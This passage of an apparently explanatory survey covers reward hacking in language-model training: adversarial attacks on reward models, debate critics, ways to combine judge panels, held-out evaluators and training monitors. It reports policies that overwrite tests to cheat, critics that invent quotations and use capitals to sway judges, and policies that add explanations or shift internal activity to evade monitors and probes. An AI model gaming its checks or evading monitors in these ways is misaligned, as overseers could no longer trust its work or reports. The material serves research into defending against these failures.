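An adversary can also attack the evaluator, so that the developer can repair it before the policy finds the same mistakes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with a method called Adv-RM. They trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The adversary's reward is

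R₁(y) − λR₂(y),

where R₁ is the target's score for answer y, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is usually greater than 1. To earn this reward, the answer must also score higher with the target than an ordinary answer to the same prompt does. In the running example, this amounts to searching for an answer that a flawed evaluator likes and an evaluator without the flaw rejects.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each answer, confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of sampled cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The first gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the second tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third rewarded answers without punctuation. Few of the attacks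 that worked on one model also worked on another, so the flaws were mostly specific to each model.

Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of the bad answers with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary answers as better, and retrained a reward model with these pairs added to its usual data. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In a separate test with a simulated standard of quality, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later in training. The process used three times as much computation, and adding many more bad answers made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the answers were too alike.

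A failed attack doesn't prove that the evaluator is sound. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained adversaries to disturb the sensor readings of simulated robots. The settings that produced the strongest adversary against one robot's policy often produced a weak one against another's, so the researchers tried 2,328 adversaries per policy, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. By the same reasoning, a reward model that resists one kind of attack may fail against an adversary with different settings.

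Adv-RM also misses any flaw that both reward models share, since it looks for disagreement between them. The choice of judge can hide such a flaw even after the adversary has found it. When Llama 405B replaced the human annotators, it confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a model from the same family, but 82% and 99% of those on the other two models. Llama 405B may have been as tolerant of gibberish as the model it was checking.

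### An opponent who argues with the judge

Debate training can help with a shared flaw because it changes what the judge knows. Suppose every evaluator has the flaw, so the trick is always approved, while the honest answer is approved with probability 0.7. A critic who points out the trick might lower its approval to 0.5, while unfair criticism of the honest answer might lower its approval to 0.6. The honest answer would then win, which no choice of evaluators could have achieved. In this invented example, the critic doesn't need to be fair, as long as its criticism hurts bad answers more than good ones.

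In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The weaker judge read the solution and the critique before voting. The solver's reward was still the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. After training, developers would use only the solver's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues want the critic to attack as hard as it can, even when the solution is correct.

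Accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the policy trained with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with an answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, though that is only two percentage points. Its larger advantage was that accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas it declined with the judge alone. This is valuable when there is no answer key, because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

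The critic had to keep learning along with the solver, because in preliminary runs with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the judge alone. A frozen critic gives the solver a fixed target, as a fixed panel does for a policy. But a critic that learns can also learn to exploit the judge. Without a limit on length, its critiques grew longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues had to penalise visible critiques that exceeded a set limit, which they varied from 50 to 150 words. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

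Even with the 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it received more reward for attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it voted, the critic invented quotations from the solution. When the solver could reply, accuracy with the weaker judge nearly matched accuracy with the standard judge and no reply. The word limit also has a drawback, since a subtle error may take more words to explain than it allows.

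*RLAC* (2025) avoids some of this by rewarding the critic only for faults that prove to be real. The critic names one thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a date in a biography, and an external tool checks it. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Forceful language therefore doesn't help the critic unless it also causes the tool to make a mistake.

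An answer must meet every requirement, so a good critic can pick the one it is most likely to fail and save the developer from checking the rest. For eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, this method needed 76,800 checks in training, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every fact. The share of correct facts was slightly higher (88.9% against 86.7%). On average, the biographies contained fewer errors (3.0 against 3.8) but also slightly fewer correct facts (24.3 against 25.1). A policy can reduce its risk of error by claiming less, which is a mild form of the refusal problem.

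The method depends on a tool that can settle the dispute, in this case a fact checker that uses Wikipedia. It would be harder to apply to advice, taste or long research tasks, where developers most need simulated evaluators.

### Rare failures and ordinary users

Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare problems. In a run with 9,600 prompts and one evaluator for each, a type that makes up one in a thousand users appears about ten times, too few for the policy to learn much from their complaints. An adversary that can identify such users can present them as often as needed. Training against one is worthwhile when a single bad failure matters more than a small loss of average quality, as it might for medical advice.

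The evidence that adversarial selection prevents exploitation of LLM judges is still indirect. The GOAT study compared adversarial with random selection, but of game partners, not judges. Group DRO and MaxMin-RLHF address neglected groups, not evaluators who make mistakes. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains chatbots to withstand changes in users' preferences, but leaves reward hacking to future work. Debate and Adv-RM address exploits, but debate adds a critic and Adv-RM repairs the evaluator, and neither chooses evaluators from a population.

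Developers can combine random and adversarial selection. Suppose a share w of the objective comes from the least satisfied 20% of evaluators and the rest from the ordinary average. With 60% flawed evaluators, the trick leads by 0.06 on the average, while honesty leads by 0.3 among the least satisfied. Honesty wins overall if

0.3w > 0.06(1 − w),

so w has to be only slightly more than one-sixth. Most of the training can then still reflect typical users. If 80% have the flaw, the trick leads by 0.18 on the average and w has to exceed three-eighths. A developer who doesn't know how common the flaw is can't calculate the right share in advance, and giving more weight to the least satisfied also gives more weight to any evaluators whose objections are mistaken.

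## How should a panel's scores be combined and checked?

A developer has to combine the evaluators' scores into a single reward before training on them, whether the evaluators were drawn at random or picked for being demanding. The rule for combining scores determines how many evaluators a model has to fool to raise its reward. No rule can reveal that all the evaluators are wrong, so the developer also needs checks from outside the panel.

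### Six ways to combine scores

Suppose nine evaluators score the two answers from the running example. The honest answer gets 0.7 from all nine, and the trick gets 1 from those it fools and 0.4 from the rest. The table compares six rules for combining the scores. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest scores and averages the other five. The penalised mean subtracts the variance from the mean, so disagreement lowers the reward. The majority vote counts a score of 0.5 or more as a pass.

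| Rule | Honest answer | Trick fools 2 | Trick fools 4 | Trick fools 5 | Trick fools 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Majority vote | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

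Each evaluator the trick fools raises its mean score a little, so, as Coste and colleagues point out, using the mean doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a single member that overrates an answer. Fooling up to four evaluators doesn't raise the median. The difference matters most for tricks that the other evaluators only mildly dislike. If they gave the trick 0.65, it would come out ahead under the mean once it fooled two evaluators, but under the median only once it fooled five.

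Only taking the minimum score still rejects a trick that fools eight evaluators. But it also lets a single evaluator who dislikes everything control the reward.

### Majority votes

Many LLM judges return only a pass or a fail, which makes voting the natural rule. If a trick fools each of nine evaluators independently with probability p, the chance that it fools a majority is

Σ C(9, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(9 − k), summed from k = 5 to k = 9,

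where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k evaluators from nine. This is about 10% when p is 0.3 and about 73% when p is 0.6. Voting suppresses flaws that a minority shares and amplifies flaws that a majority shares, and larger panels strengthen both effects.

A developer can lower the number of objections needed to reject an answer. If three objections out of nine are enough, a trick that fools each evaluator with probability 0.6 passes 23% of the time, compared with 73% under a majority vote. The lower threshold also rejects more good answers. If each evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, the panel rejects about 5% of them, compared with 0.1% under a majority vote.

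*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested such a veto with 14 language models that checked other models' outputs. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs. Allowing any four models to reject an output raised this to 30.9%, and 95.5% of valid outputs still passed. The veto still missed most invalid outputs because the models were biased towards approval.

These calculations also assume that judges err independently, which LLM judges rarely do. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. If equally accurate judges had erred independently, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

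### When one judge breaks

Sometimes a judge malfunctions rather than misjudging an answer. It may refuse to answer, give everything full marks, or write something that the scoring software can't read and records as zero. *RoPoLL* found unreadable output in about 0.6% of judgements on one dataset and 3.4% on another, with a rate of 33% for the smallest judge.

Statisticians describe such failures with the Huber contamination model. Judge i usually gives a score that is noisy but right on average. With probability α_i, it gives a bad score instead, which can be anything. If y is the true score and μ_i is the average of judge i's bad scores, the mean of N judges is off by

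(1/N) Σ α_i (μ_i − y).

The model does not limit μ_i, so one bad judge can shift the mean by any amount, however many good judges there are. Suppose eight judges correctly score an answer 3 and a ninth scores it 30. The mean is then 6, but it rises to 336 if the ninth judge gives 3,000. The median is 3 in both cases.

This requires scores outside the scale, which software can reject. On an enforced scale of 1 to 5, the ninth judge could raise the mean by at most 0.22, though that may still be enough to change which of two similar answers wins.

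The breakdown point of a rule for combining scores is the smallest share of bad scores that can push the result arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean and the minimum, one bad score is enough. A trimmed mean withstands as many bad scores as it drops from each end, and a median withstands any number below half. No sensible rule can do better than the median, because when most scores are bad, they can look the same as a sound majority.

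*RoPoLL* replaces the mean with the geometric median, which is useful when judges score several attributes, such as correctness and clarity. Each judge's scores y_i are then a point in space, and the geometric median is the point z that minimises

Σ ‖z − y_i‖,

the total distance to all the judges. The algorithm starts from the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, recomputes the weighted mean, and repeats until the estimate settles. If most judges are near (2.5, 2.5), a judge who gives (0, 5) gets little weight. With one attribute, the geometric median is just the ordinary median.

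The researchers tested panels of three judges by replacing some of their scores with bad ones. When 40% of the scores were wildly out of range, the typical error on one dataset was about 4,951 with the mean and 9.2 with the geometric median. In a more realistic test, they set 30% of the judges' verdicts to random extremes within the scale, and the error was about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median. The three judges had 38 billion parameters in total. A single judge with 675 billion parameters, corrupted at the same rate, had an error of 1.55. When the bad scores were all zeros, the mean and the geometric median differed little. With no corruption, the geometric median was at most 6.4% worse than the mean.

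The researchers injected the bad scores at random, whereas training pushes a policy toward answers that many judges overrate at once. Even random injection can give most of a panel this small bad scores. At a rate of 30%, at least two of the three judges have bad scores 22% of the time.

### Panels as a source of reward

Combining judges' scores doesn't always improve training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The model scored 0.257 on a health benchmark before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after training with a single judge, depending on which of five judges was used. Training on the mean of two judges' scores gave 0.307, lower than the 0.338 from training with the better of those two alone.

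The pair became more useful when the researchers ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5% of the total, by giving each one the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so that GRPO made it neither more nor less likely. The benchmark score rose to 0.347. The best version, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364. GPT-4o-mini graded this benchmark and was also a training judge in some of the panels, so the scores may partly reflect its biases. On science questions with an answer key, the best panel scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%.

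*EvoLM* (2026) found that training with a single judge produced a better policy (69.3%) than training with five small judges (66.2–67.7%), whichever of five rules was used to combine their scores. The paper suggests that the judges used their scales differently, so averaging distorted the ranking. One of the training judges also scored the final policies, which may have favoured a policy trained on a single judge's scores.

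Penalising or ignoring disagreement can't correct an error that all the judges share, as the reward model ensembles showed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a panel's own scores can't reveal such an error. If nine judges all score an answer 0.9, it may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.4 and all nine overrate it by 0.5. To tell which, the developer needs an outside standard, such as an answer key or a human verdict.

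When a noisy standard underrates an answer, all the judges seem to overrate it, which looks exactly like a flaw they share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two standards with unrelated errors solves this, because a mistake in one doesn't appear in the other. An exact checker and a held-out judge would be a better pair than two similar language models.

### Raters who misreport on purpose

Human raters may have a stake in the result and can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while answer B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the qualities in A that the second rater values, the first rater's reported score for A falls to 0. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and the first rater gains at the second's expense.

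*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that an existing method for learning from diverse raters gives them a reason to lie. It proves the same about MaxMin-RLHF, the worst-case method of Chakraborty and colleagues. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the resulting policy almost worthless to the group.

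A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. With k raters, however, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and both kinds of rule can ignore what nearly everyone wants.

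Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. Exaggerated ratings and a broken judge's scores both move a median much less than a mean.

The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. As the number of raters also grows, the policy approaches the best possible one. These guarantees assume that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, that the policy can vary those features independently, and that the comparisons cover the range of possible policies. Real chatbots may not meet any of these conditions. A coordinated majority of raters can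 still move a median to any value.

### Watching with held-out evaluators

Held-out evaluators can show when a policy has stopped improving and started to exploit its judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with a single judge and checked them every 25 steps with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured how often all three rejected a rubric criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

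With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, while the score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so the reward did not reveal the decline. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they checked their policy every 20 steps with a judge from another model family. That judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only for occasional checks. They argue that a constant bias in either judge can't explain the divergence, because it would shift a curve up or down without changing its direction.

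A developer should hold out the scoring instructions as well as the judges, because using different models isn't enough if they follow the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three held-out judges compare the untrained model with a policy trained using the stronger judge. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding.

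Held-out models may still share flaws with the training judge, which is one reason the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements. Reviewing 100 random answers gives a 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears in 3% of answers, but only a 10% chance of finding one that appears in 0.1%. Reviewers can find rare exploits more efficiently by starting with answers whose reward has risen sharply or on which judges disagree. They also need to read some answers that every judge scores highly, since shared flaws produce no disagreement.

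### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's answers, where π₀ is the original model. The objective becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a trick scores 0.3 higher than every other answer to a prompt, and the original model uses it 1% of the time. The best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of the trick by e^(0.3/β), so it uses the trick 80% of the time when β = 0.05 and 17% of the time when β = 0.1. The same formula applies to a genuine improvement that starts out equally rare, so the penalty holds back good changes as much as bad ones.

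Experimental results conflict on whether a KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting its judge. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that imitated a larger one. They tried penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 with a judge that didn't reason before scoring, and every policy exploited it to a similar extent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty prevented severe exploitation of a small judge on school mathematics. Penalising large gradients, which tended to appear when exploitation began, gave better final results than the KL penalty. The two studies may differ partly because the mathematics judge could see the correct answer, which gave the policy an honest way to earn a high reward.

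Another option is to stop training when exploitation begins. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking worked better than a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when scores on separate tests fall. In simulated workloads, 98% of the runs it stopped were exploiting their reward, but it has not been tested on real training runs. Stopping doesn't fix the judge's flaw, so the developer still has to repair the judge before continuing training.

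### Predicting the first exploit

A developer can also look for likely exploits before training. Lyu and colleagues multiply how often the policy produces a worthless pattern by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying the result by the number of answers per step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6. One that makes up 0.3% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7.

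In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. This threshold came from four judges. In eight of nine runs with three other judges, it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur. The audit needed 4,000 sample answers, about 5% of the number in one training run.

Blocking the predicted exploit delayed the problem by only 10 or 20 steps. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the pattern that had won an earlier run, another pattern took over. A developer would have to lower the exposure of every dangerous pattern, for example by using a panel. If nine independent judges each accept a pattern 30% of the time, a majority of them will accept it 10% of the time, which cuts its exposure to a third.

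The method works only for patterns the developer already knows to look for. The policy in these experiments was also too small to produce the 14 patterns often enough by itself (only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any of them), so the researchers planted them. The results show which of several available exploits a policy adopts first, but not whether a larger model would develop a new one.

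### Monitors that change the reward

A monitor looks for cheating during training, and developers can use its alarms to penalise or discard suspicious answers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitors on a 4-billion-parameter model. In the main setting, the model wrote programs and could cheat by overwriting the tests. The monitors were either LLM judges or probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

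Simple penalties from either monitor failed in most runs because the policy learned to evade them. For example, when the judge was the monitor, the share of cheating answers that had an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A policy can learn which cheating answers a real monitor consistently misses, but it can't learn to exploit random errors.

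The evasion also carried over to other judges. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used as the monitor fell by 43% during training, and the accuracy of three judges the policy had never trained against fell by 30–34% on the same answers.

A heavier penalty suppressed more cheating but strengthened the incentive to evade the monitor. At the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them stopped the policy from changing its internal activity to evade the probe, but the policy could still find kinds of cheating that the probe missed. Discarding flagged answers brought no benefit with LLM judges.

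Using easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits took hold only on hard prompts, where honest answers seldom earn a reward.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, more sensitive monitors and either a stronger judge or discarding. In medical chats, this cut the rate at which the policy agreed with patients' wrong guesses by 22–23 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained with no reward for agreeing. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge cut the rate of made-up facts by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9.

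### When a held-out evaluator stops being independent

A monitor that affects the reward is no longer a held-out evaluator. An evaluator that supplies no reward can still lose its independence if the developer uses its verdicts to decide when to stop training, which version to keep or how to change the next run, because each of these choices favours policies that the evaluator overrates.

Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 20 equally good policies, and the held-out evaluator typically overrates or underrates each by 0.02. The winner's score will be about 0.04 too high on average, or 0.05 with 100 policies. Testing on more questions doesn't help if the error comes from the evaluator's preference for a certain style. Information about the evaluator leaks through the developer's decisions, just as it leaks when a policy queries a fixed panel repeatedly.

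Afrin and Shihab give a condition under which repeated selection remains safe. If a panel's errors are initially unbiased and have variance v, the panel overrates the best of K candidates by at most √(2v ln K) on average. This still holds when earlier scores guide later candidates, provided that the errors on each new candidate remain unbiased, with variance no greater than v, given the search so far. A developer who revises the training until the held-out score improves may break that condition, because the revisions can favour whatever the evaluator overrates.

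An automated search can quickly break an LLM judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and every rating defaulted to 3 out of 5. The system accepted the rewrite because the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

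Wahi's remedy is to let fixed mechanical checks overrule any approval by a language model. The system also keeps some test cases hidden from the models that propose changes, and includes others that can be passed only by cheating, so a perfect score reveals cheating. For policy training, a developer could use one held-out evaluator to decide when to stop training, and reserve a second, from another model family, for a single test at the end. If the policy fails and the developer changes the training in response, the next version needs a new final evaluator.

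### Which guard addresses which failure

| Guard | Failure it addresses | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random evaluators | Flaws in a few evaluators | Most evaluators share the flaw, or the trick costs no approval elsewhere |
| Drawing evaluators late and hiding who they are | Fitting answers to a known panel or person | The request itself reveals who will judge |
| Median or trimmed mean | A few broken judges or exaggerating raters | Bad scores exceed the rule's breakdown point |
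| Minimum or veto | Flaws that most evaluators share but some don't | One mistaken evaluator blocks good answers |
| Penalising or ignoring disagreement | Errors specific to one judge | All the judges make the same error |
| Critics and debate | Faults the judge misses until someone points them out | The critic learns to mislead the judge |
| Held-out evaluators and early stopping | Exploitation that grows during training | The evaluators share the flaw, or their verdicts have guided too many choices |
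| Answer keys and informed human reviewers | Flaws that language models share | No key exists, or the reviewers make the same mistake |
| Limit on the policy's movement | Exploits that are rare at the start | The reward for the exploit outweighs the penalty |
| Exposure audit | Known exploits the policy already produces | The policy finds a new exploit |
| Monitor | A known kind of cheating | The policy learns to evade it |

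If the same language model supplies the panel's judges, the monitor and the held-out evaluator, a single flaw in that model can make all three safeguards fail.
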